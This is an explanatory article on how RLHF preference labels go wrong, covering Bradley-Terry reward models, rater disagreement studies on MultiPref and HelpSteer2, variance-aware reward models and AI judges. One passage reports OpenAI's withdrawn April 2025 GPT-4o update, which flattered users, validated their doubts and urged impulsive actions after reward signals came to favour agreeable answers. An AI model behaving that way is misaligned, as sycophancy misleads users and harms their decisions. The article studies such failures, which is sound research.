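# Attributing bad preference labels to the prompt, the model or the rater

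## What does a low rating tell a reward model, and what can be wrong with it?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' responses. Usually, someone reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these marks to predict which responses people will prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It depends on the marks being accurate, but they can be misleading. A response may lose a comparison because it was bad, but also because the request left out something important, the rater made a mistake, or the rater's tastes differ from other people's.

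### From a rating to a score

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), by Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, includes the example question "Is coffee good for you?" The question, with any instructions and earlier conversation, is the prompt. The language model in training, or policy model, writes two responses to it. Suppose the short one says that coffee is fine for most people but that it depends on your health, and the long one runs to five paragraphs, mostly about antioxidants and mental alertness. The rater, whoever or whatever judges the responses, picks the short one. The two responses and the label recording this choice make up a preference pair, and the long answer's "low rating" means only that it lost the comparison. The label doesn't include a reason for the choice. The long answer may still be good, since a good answer can lose to a better one.

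The developer then fits a reward model, which takes in a prompt with one response and puts out a number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(short preferred to long) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = score(short) − score(long)

The difference m is the margin. At a margin of 0, the chance of preferring the short answer is 50%. At 1.39, e^(−1.39) is about 0.25, so the chance is 1/1.25, or 80%. At −1.39 it is 20%. The chance depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a score by itself is neither good nor bad.

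During fitting, each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the margin at 1.39, a label for the short answer adds 0.22 and a label for the long answer adds 1.61. Training shifts the scores to reduce the total penalty. More surprising labels push harder on the margin, so a label for the long answer pushes with a strength of 0.8, four times the 0.2 for a label for the short answer. Mistaken labels therefore tend to have extra influence, because many of them will be surprising. If 100 raters compare these two answers and 80 choose the short one, the pushes cancel (80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8) when the margin is about 1.39, regardless of why the other 20 chose the long one.

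The last step trains the policy model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its response using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Raters' opinions reach the policy model only through those signals. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy model directly on the preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry assumption built into its loss function.

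### Who does the rating

Paid annotators still do this work for the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers it engages through data work platforms, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Users rate responses too, often by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and OpenAI has used those clicks as a reward signal. Developers also prompt language models, called AI judges, to rate or compare responses in place of a person. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, from 2022, trains on such comparisons. For tasks with checkable results, developers use automatic tests, such as running a piece of code or comparing a sum with its known answer. Developers combine these sources. OpenAI assesses whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model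 behaviour, and whether users like them, and it says that the relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

These raters have different information. The user who asked about coffee knows their own medical history, even if they left it out of the prompt. A paid annotator or an AI judge has to guess at the user's circumstances. An automatic test is consistent, but it covers only what its author thought to check, which is little for the coffee question.

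### Four stories behind one low rating

Suppose again that the short answer won.

Perhaps the user has hypertension and didn't mention it. Malaviya and colleagues imagine the assistant asking "Do you have hypertension?" and the user saying yes, and they note that a reply about antioxidants and alertness would be unacceptable to people with certain health conditions. The long answer then fails this user but may suit the next one. The prompt is underspecified because it omits the context that determines which response is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, suspect that this is the normal situation. The best reply to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor, and the best reply about etiquette on where the asker lives. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's term "basic" for a value judgment that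 is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and they think that many comparisons, perhaps most, require raters to make non-basic judgments.

The rating might instead be low because the answer was false. For example, the long answer might state in its third paragraph that ordinary coffee contains no caffeine. In that case, the policy model made a mistake and the rater caught it.

The rater may also have misread the answer. Suppose the long answer correctly says that decaffeinated coffee contains little caffeine, but the rater skims past the word "decaffeinated" and marks the sentence down as false. This is rater error, a label that the rater would withdraw on reflection or that conflicts with a checkable fact.

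Or the rater may have read both answers carefully, found nothing wrong with either, and chosen the shorter one because they like short answers. An equally careful rater might have chosen the long one. This is legitimate disagreement, in which people give different labels for valid reasons because their readings, needs or tastes differ.

The recorded label is the same in every case, with the short response preferred to the long one. The false claim about caffeine is in the text, so a capable reward model could learn to spot it, but the user's hypertension and the rater's taste aren't recorded. More than one explanation can be true at once, since a rater who dislikes long answers is more likely to skim and misread them. Raters disagree often enough for this to matter in practice. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between annotators choosing between two responses, and Malaviya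 and colleagues found that agreement tended to rise once evaluators saw the missing context.

### When a low rating is a wrong label

Why a response lost is a separate question from whether its label is wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. If the long answer really did say that coffee has no caffeine, the response was bad and the low rating is correct. The reward model needs to learn from that rating, so removing it as a "bad label" would make the data worse. If the rater overlooked a word, the label is wrong in the ordinary sense.

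The hypertension case is harder. The user's label correctly records which answer is better for that user, but if the developer stores it with a prompt that doesn't mention blood pressure, the reward model learns that the short answer is better for anyone who asks. If a paid annotator had rated the answers instead, they might have pictured a healthy stranger and chosen the long one. That label might be reasonable given only the prompt and still be wrong for the person who typed it. No one can tell whether the label is correct until someone decides whom it is meant to represent. The same is true of a label that reflects taste. It accurately records what one rater likes, and it is an error only if the developer treats it as evidence of what everyone likes, or if the instructions told raters to ignore length.

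The policy model's mistakes are also distinct from the reward model's. A policy model makes a mistake when it writes a bad response, and a reward model makes one when it gives a response the wrong score. If the policy model writes the caffeine falsehood and the reward model scores it below the short answer, only the policy model has made a mistake. Conversely, if raters kept misreading careful long answers, a reward model could match their labels perfectly and still score good answers too low. Training would then steer the policy model away from writing them.

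With an underspecified prompt, the reward model's own error can have two parts, which Pitis and colleagues separate with a short inequality. In their scheme the Bradley-Terry formula applies to what the user intends, and the prompt is only a partial description of that intention. Let c be the true context and g the context that the reward model in effect assumes. Write m(c) for the true margin and r(c) and r(g) for the reward model's margins under each context. Then

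|m(c) − r(g)| ≤ |m(c) − r(c)| + |r(c) − r(g)|

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the error that would remain if the reward model had the true context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose that for a user with hypertension, the true margin is 2 in favour of the short answer. Given the diagnosis, the reward model would put the margin at 1.5. Without it, the model scores the answers as if for a healthy reader and rates the long one higher, giving a margin of −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the preference and 2.5 from the missing diagnosis. Ordinary reward models have no explicit step for inferring context, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge; they assume one for the analysis. The split still matters for deciding what to do next, because more ratings of the same bare prompt would not supply the diagnosis.

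Sometimes the reward signal itself is at fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which OpenAI considered often useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Offline evaluations and a small user trial had generally looked good, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The policy model wrote the flattery, but its training had rewarded it for doing so. The individual ratings need not have been errors, since people who pressed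 thumbs-up may well have liked what they read. It is hard to say how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

### An older account of disagreement

Researchers were asking what to blame for a surprising label well before chatbots. In the early 2010s, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty were collecting labels for software that extracts medical facts from text. For *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (2013), they showed online workers 300 sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles, each with two terms highlighted. They asked which of 12 relations, such as "treats" or "causes", each sentence expressed between the terms. Project leaders commonly took disagreement as a sign of poor work or a poorly defined task, and wrote ever more detailed guidelines to get rid of it. Aroyo and Welty proposed using the disagreement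 as information instead.

Their later article, *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), names three possible sources of disagreement: the item, the label scheme and the worker. One example is a sentence about people using DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Workers disagreed about whether it expresses a relation between antibiotics and typhus, because it only hints at one. They all agreed on a plainer sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. For another sentence, which links a drug to a disease, workers were divided between "causes" and "side effect". The label scheme caused this disagreement, because even experts could not reliably tell those two categories apart in a text. Disagreement also arose because some workers did the job badly. Aroyo and Welty matched the three sources to the corners of the "triangle of reference", a 1923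 diagram by C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards that connects a sign, the thing it refers to and the person interpreting it.

The corners affect one another, which makes blame hard to assign. Careful workers may disagree about an unclear sentence, and the disagreement makes them look careless. Aroyo and Welty therefore removed the least clear sentences before scoring the workers. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a later version of the method, weights each worker's score by the quality of the items the worker was given.

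The scheme is still in use, but the worker's corner has changed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) places demographics, emotional state and experience there, which can lead annotators to different and equally valid judgments. Its example of an ambiguous item is a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. The hidden hypertension is a similar case. Everyday practice may have changed less. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the field for still treating human disagreement as technical noise.

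Preference labels fit the triangle with some adjustment. The prompt and its two responses are the item, "which is better?" is the label scheme, and the rater is the worker. The worker corner must cover both raters who misread and raters who prefer short answers, although only the misreading produces a wrong label. The item also needs to be divided into prompt and responses. Aroyo and Welty's workers were asked only what a sentence meant, whereas a rater comparing two answers about coffee is judging their quality. A low rating may therefore mean that the prompt was unclear, or that the prompt was clear and the answer was bad. Aroyo and Welty also held that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. That is difficult to accept for preference data, because a response can be factually wrong however many raters like it.

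## What are raters disagreeing about when they prefer different responses?

A single label doesn't explain a rater's choice, but several raters' labels for the same pair of responses at least show whether they disagree. These separate labels are scarce because developers usually merge them into a majority vote or an average. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the separate labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tried to determine why the raters disagreed. They concluded that most disagreement comes from unclear prompts and personal taste. They had better support for their second conclusion, that standard reward models fail to register this disagreement.

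### Two datasets with the disagreement left in

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each. *ResponseRank* (2025), a later paper that trains reward models on the same data, reports that two were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts, meaning they had a graduate degree in the relevant field. The raters compared the two responses directly and could call a tie or mark one as slightly or significantly better.

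HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released in 2024, has about 12,000 pairs of responses. Three to five raters per pair scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, counting a gap of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

The public version of *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains much less disagreement than NVIDIA collected, because NVIDIA and its vendor filtered the ratings. Three raters scored each response, two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart, and only the three closest ratings were kept. The vendor also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed widely. These steps removed about half of all the ratings. Cohen's kappa, a measure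 of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness. Clearer guidelines probably produced some of that rise, but discarding outlying ratings raises agreement automatically, even if the outliers were right. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that raters can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding, and Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded ratings.

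A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Raters on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

These rates don't by themselves show that people want different things. If all four MultiPref raters favoured the same response but each independently marked the wrong one 10% of the time, about 34% of pairs would still have at least one vote on each side (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). Finding out whether raters made mistakes or split for another reason requires reading the pairs.

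### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently. The shares below are percentages of diverging pairs.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | 20% | 22% |
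| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

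A pair of responses falls under underspecification when they address different but valid readings of the prompt. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described a robust and scalable server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt, as the real program would. A rater who wanted a description would choose differently from one who wanted a simulation.

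Style accounts for the largest shares of disagreement between raters. For a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. In another pair, both responses gave a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and the choice depended on which one's nonsense the rater preferred.

Refusals divided raters too. One MultiPref prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other began to list some. Two of the four refusal-related causes of disagreement, safety and comparisons between two refusals, don't appear in the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because of its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. NVIDIA took more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users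 had chosen to share, and it told raters to flag unsafe content. The share of disagreements from each cause could therefore be quite different in a dataset with other prompts.

The last class covers mistakes in the responses. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss this mistake.

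The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because one pair can have several causes of disagreement. For instance, the necklace answers differ in both format and length, and the label alone doesn't show which of the two mattered.

### How far to trust the coding

The samples have only 50 to 100 pairs, so a true share of 20% could easily come out ten points too high or too low, and the difference between 14% and 24% for errors may be due to chance. The coders also agreed only moderately. Kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when their full lists of causes for a pair had to match. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62.

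A more serious problem is that the reasons came from the coders, not the raters. A coder who sees a long answer, a short answer and a split vote will naturally attribute the split to length. But responses often differ in length even when raters agree, and the raters may have been thinking about something else. A more direct test for underspecification is to add the missing context and ask again, as Malaviya and colleagues did.

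The list also has no entry for a rater who wasn't paying attention. The "errors" it includes are the policy model's, so it groups a rater who overlooked a false claim, which is a rater error, with one who noticed the claim and thought it minor. Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of disagreements. That may be right, but if a rater chose carelessly between two responses of different lengths, the resulting disagreement would look just like a difference in taste.

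In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that in the restored HelpSteer2 ratings, raters' helpfulness scores for the same response were at least two points apart in 43% of cases. Correctness scores were that far apart in 42% of cases, although correctness should depend less on taste. If this is because raters often disagree about facts, errors may cause more of the disagreement than the coders could see. But raters' overall impression of a response may instead affect how accurate they think it is. That is plausible, since Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness scores.

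Mistakes that every rater makes never appear as disagreement. If all the raters had missed the error about the sieve, the pair could have counted as unanimous, and nobody studying splits would have looked at it. So the 14% and 24% can't serve as estimates of how often labels are wrong.

Researchers can ask raters for their reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use a shared rubric to score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than the raters), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical philosophy.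 One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third put cultural context first, which led them to score the same text differently.

This is better evidence of legitimate disagreement than a coder's inference, although people can give tidy reasons for a hasty judgment after making it. The psychiatrists also scored responses one at a time, and some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A harsh rater and a lenient one may still prefer the same response out of two, so poor agreement on scores doesn't necessarily mean conflicting preference labels.

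### Experts and lay raters

If missed errors cause much of the disagreement, experts should often choose differently from non-experts. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of experts and members of the general public on 209 pairs of responses covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and other subjects. The experts were highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training. Each group judged whether the first response was better than the second, worse or the same. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and named opposite winners on only 4.5%. In most disagreements, one group saw a difference in quality where the other saw none. Among pairs with a better-or-worse verdict, the groups agreed on 77% and named opposite winners on 6.5%.

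*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes a larger comparison using MultiPref. The two experts who judged each pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so "the expert view" of half the pairs depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Jha avoided such rules by keeping only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed among themselves and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves. The two groups still preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs. The true rate may well be higher, because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier.

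Expertise makes some difference, but it can't be the main reason raters split if two experts disagree with each other half the time. The groups don't differ mainly on close calls either. Jha sorted pairs by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses, and the groups' majorities differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% from the most unequal ones. This is only a rough test, because a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, but the result doesn't fit the idea that raters disagree simply because the two responses are equally good.

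### Do reward models notice?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement between raters should shrink the difference between the two responses' reward scores. Developers usually prevent this by training on the majority vote, which gives a three-to-one split the same label as a unanimous vote.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority label or on every rater's label separately, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the majority-trained model gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning. Training on all labels lowered this to 67%. Both models were about as confident on pairs where raters diverged as on pairs where they agreed. The extra labels lowered the model's confidence everywhere, when they should have lowered it specifically on the pairs that divide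 people. Skywork's public 27-billion-parameter reward model gave its favoured response a 76% chance even on pairs that most raters had called ties.

The researchers then tested whether small margins could detect significantly diverging pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing scores 0.5. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small margin was, if anything, a slight sign that raters agreed. The largest model, a 70-billion-parameter one from NVIDIA, scored lowest.

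Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, reached a similar result with a much simpler taxonomy. They classified response pairs by whether the prompt has one correct answer or several, and whether the two responses differ or paraphrase each other. Three annotators sorted 150 pairs from six datasets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A small reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 when the prompt had one correct answer and 0.572 when it had several. Whether the responses were paraphrases made almost no difference to the correlation (0.631 against 0.640).

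This suggests that the difficulty comes from the prompt, but "several correct answers" could mean either that the prompt lacks a detail or that the choice is a matter of taste. Part of the gap also comes from the mix of datasets, since the correlations were closer (0.835 and 0.691) on the four datasets that the reward model had trained on. The annotators were guessing other people's preferences, so the reward model may sometimes have been right where they were wrong.

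### Predicting the spread as well as the score

A margin near zero is ambiguous. Perhaps nobody sees much difference between the responses, or perhaps half the raters strongly want one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that gives each response two numbers, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ that represents how much raters vary around it. For responses A and B, the difference in reward then follows a normal distribution with

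mean = μ_A − μ_B

standard deviation = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ was set higher during training for pairs that more raters had called ties, because people tend to judge similar responses alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

Suppose the two means are equal. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while about 23% will significantly prefer one response and another 23% will significantly prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model would give each response a 50% chance of winning in both cases. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares resemble the labels raters gave.

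One method for finding contested pairs calculates |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with the weight λ tuned on separate data. Low values suggest disagreement. Its AUROC for detecting contested pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted raters' choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry did. A 2023 version that ignored ties and the strength of preferences did worse at both tasks. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution over the five possible scores reached an AUROC of 0.648. All of these are only somewhat better than guessing, since an AUROC of 0.615 means ranking a contested pair above an uncontested one about 62 times in 100. A large σ could also come from differing tastes, an ambiguous prompt or careless raters, so developers still have to look for the cause.

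The strength labels matter because either-or choices alone don't determine a unique set of means and standard deviations, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, all the predicted choice probabilities stay the same. The fixed cut-offs in Zhang and colleagues' model rule out that particular change, because doubling would turn slight preferences into significant ones. But many datasets record only the choice. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on choices alone, it performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

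One remedy adds two labels to each response, one for whether it meets a low bar for quality and one for whether it meets a high bar. This raised the accuracy of small models trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1% on the RewardBench benchmark. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned.

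A mean and a variance also can't describe raters who split into two groups. Wang, He and colleagues found separate clusters of helpfulness ratings for 28% of HelpSteer2 responses and separate clusters of overall preferences for 37% of MultiPref pairs, though each item had so few raters that a cluster may be one person. They built a reward model that draws many sample scores for each response without assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Its samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses to which raters had given both low and high helpfulness scores, but also for 38% of the responses on which raters were within a point of each other, so the model often predicts a split where the ratings show none.

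### AI judges pick a winner anyway

AI judges can call a tie, but they seldom use ties to signal disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot benchmark. On MultiPref, it declared a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. When raters had significant preferences on both sides, the figure was 76.0%. Picking a winner can be reasonable, since a three-to-one split has a majority. But a reader can't tell from the verdicts which ones a quarter or half of the raters would reject.

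Studies also conflict on whether LLM judges agree more with experts or with lay raters. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their experts on 64% of pairs and with the lay group on 44%. These figures come from 85 pairs chosen because the two groups had labelled them inconsistently, so they don't measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people in general. On MultiPref, Jha found that three open-weight judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The studies used different judges and defined "expert" differently. When the responses swapped places, two of Jha's judges reversed their verdict on about a quarter of pairs, and the third did so on 45%.

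The judges' preferences are clearer for particular kinds of response. When human raters had split between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, Zhang and colleagues' judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and the one that only stated an inability to comply 22%.

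Two sensible strategies for an underspecified prompt are to answer several readings at once or to ask the user what they meant. The judge gave the first an average of 8.48 out of 10 and the second 6.94. The responses came from three different models and weren't matched in pairs, so part of the gap could reflect which model wrote what. A simpler explanation than bias against clarification is that a clarifying question helps in the next turn, after the user has replied, and the judge scored the conversation before that reply.

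Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. They used their reward model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts and read them. In 21 cases some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those cases one of the models had asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. These counts are small but match the larger comparison. The researchers propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the judge from penalising clarifying questions, but the benchmark would no longer test how models handle unclear requests.

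## Can the cause of a bad label be read off the ratings alone?

Zhang and colleagues had to read the responses to infer why raters disagreed, because votes come without reasons. Inferring the cause from the pattern of votes would take less work, but it is impossible with one anonymous vote per rater, however many raters there are. Asking the same raters again, clarifying the prompt or mixing in questions with known answers can each rule out some causes, but only under assumptions about how people make mistakes.

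### Three explanations of the same 68%

For the earlier PostgreSQL request, response A is the command prompt and response B is the first-person description. Suppose 68% of raters prefer A.

A could be only slightly better, with a true margin of 0.75, even if all the raters understand the request in the same way and make no mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)), or 68%.

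Or the raters could be careless. A is clearly better, with a margin of 1.39, so attentive raters would choose it 80% of the time. But the flip rate is 20%, so one label in five is reversed at random. A's share is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The prompt could instead have two readings. About 69% of raters think the user wants a simulation, and 31% think the user wants a description. Each group strongly prefers the response that fits its reading, by a margin of 4, so it chooses that response 98% of the time. The share of ratings favoring A is 0.687 × 0.982 + 0.313 × 0.018, which is again 0.68.

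A reward model that fits this pair perfectly will learn a margin of 0.75 in all three cases, though that is the true margin only if the choice was a close call. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a thousand raters would give A about 680 votes under each explanation. Measuring agreement between raters doesn't help either, because the chance that two raters both choose A or both choose B is 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%, in all three cases.

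Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a general version of this. In their model each rater has a stable type, which could be a set of values, a way of reading the task or anything else that lasts. The type determines how likely the rater is to prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and a rater with no preference tosses a coin. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Three numbers then describe the pair:

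- μ, the average vote (here 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36)
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between types in their average vote
- α, the share of judgments in which the rater has no preference

Anonymous votes determine μ exactly. They leave open every combination of τ and α that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With μ at 0.36, α could be anything from 0 to 0.64. If α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.87. Setting α to 0.64 gives a fourth explanation of the 68%, in which raters prefer A in 36% of judgments, have no preference in the other 64%, and pick A in half of those by chance.

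### Asking the same raters again

Suppose the same raters judge the pair a second time. If the pair was a close call, or if the raters were careless, the second label is a fresh draw with the same odds, so a rater repeats their choice only 56% of the time. If the prompt has two readings and raters stick to theirs, they repeat their choice 0.982² + 0.018², or 96%, of the time. Twenty raters would usually be enough to see the difference, since about 11 would repeat their choice in the first case and 19 in the second.

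The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others measures persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues showed that this gap equals τ/2. In the two-readings case, τ is about 0.80, which gives the 40-point gap between 96% self-agreement and 56% agreement with others.

All this assumes that the two judgments are independent once the rater's type is fixed. A rater who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it, and one who misses the same word both times will make the same mistake. Either would raise self-agreement even if there were only one reading. The argument also assumes that each rater keeps the same reading. If raters chose a reading afresh each time, self-agreement would fall back to 56%. Real raters are often inconsistent, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that their inconsistency tends in particular directions,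 which doesn't fit random mistakes.

The Bradley-Terry model's 68% could describe one person's choices on many occasions or many people's choices on one occasion. The calculation for the close call used the first interpretation. If instead 68% of people have a settled taste for A and 32% for B, nearly everyone will repeat their choice even though the prompt is perfectly clear. A retest therefore separates lasting differences between raters from temporary ones. A lasting difference may come from how raters read the prompt, their tastes or a false belief.

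Stating the intended reading in the prompt can show whether raters disagreed because they read the request differently or because their tastes differ. If they read it differently, changing the request to "Show me what a PostgreSQL server would display" should raise A's share from 68% to about 98%, and changing it to ask for a description should lower A's share to about 2%. If everyone had already read it as a request for a simulation, the first change would leave the share at 68%, whether the cause was a close call, carelessness or taste. The test works only if the added words don't change anything else about which response is better.

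A "no preference" button measures α directly if raters use it honestly, but it doesn't show whether they pressed it because the responses were equally good, they couldn't compare them, or they didn't want to answer.

Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on artificial data. They created three groups of pairs, each needing a different action (averaging out the noise, personalising the response or asking for more information), and gave all three groups the same mix of average votes. A rule that used only the votes chose the right action about as often as chance. Repeated judgments identified the pairs that needed personalising, and the "no preference" option identified those that needed more information. Distinguishing all three groups required both. The data came from the same model as the theorems, so the test confirms the mathematics, but we learn little from it about real raters.

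Identifying the cause from ratings alone could also take a lot of data. With the simulation's settings, their 95% reliability guarantee requires around 9,000 repeated judgments for a single pair. That is a worst-case bound, and the simulation used at most 64, but developers often collect only three to five labels per pair.

By pooling many pairs, developers can estimate how often a person would repeat a choice without needing anyone to label the same pair twice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use data in which each label is linked to another by the same person, usually on a different pair. They train a model to predict both labels jointly, then give it the same pair twice to get the estimate. The estimate is only as good as the model's ability to generalise from one pair to another.

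### Close call or careless raters?

A retest can't tell a close call from carelessness, because self-agreement is 56% in both cases. What's missing is the raters' accuracy, and one way to measure that is to plant comparisons with known answers among the ordinary ones. If raters get a share f of these wrong, and their mistakes on ordinary pairs are equally common and equally random, then

share an attentive rater would give A = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

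If raters make no mistakes, the result is 68%, so it was a close call. If their mistake rate f is 20%, the result is 0.48 / 0.6, or 80%, and the margin is 1.39. The weak point is the assumption that f is the same for ordinary comparisons as for questions with indisputable answers. Those questions are probably easier, so they may make raters look more accurate than they are.

Raters known to be accurate could judge the pair instead. They would choose A 68% of the time if the choice was close and 80% of the time if the original raters were careless. Telling those two rates apart with confidence would take about 200 judgments.

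Mistakes may also be more common in one direction, for example if raters often overlook errors in long answers but rarely imagine errors in short ones. *CleanRM* (2026) allows for this with two rates, μ for a true preference recorded as its opposite and ν for the reverse mistake. (This μ is unrelated to the average vote above.) The correction becomes (observed share − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). The method estimates both rates, which may differ from one example to the next, by matching noisy labels to a few clean ones on similar examples. According to its theorem, the estimated rates converge on the true rates if the recovered preferences converge on the true preferences. This is a strong condition, because the true preferences are what the developer is trying to find. The clean labels must also include both outcomes in every neighbourhood of similar examples.

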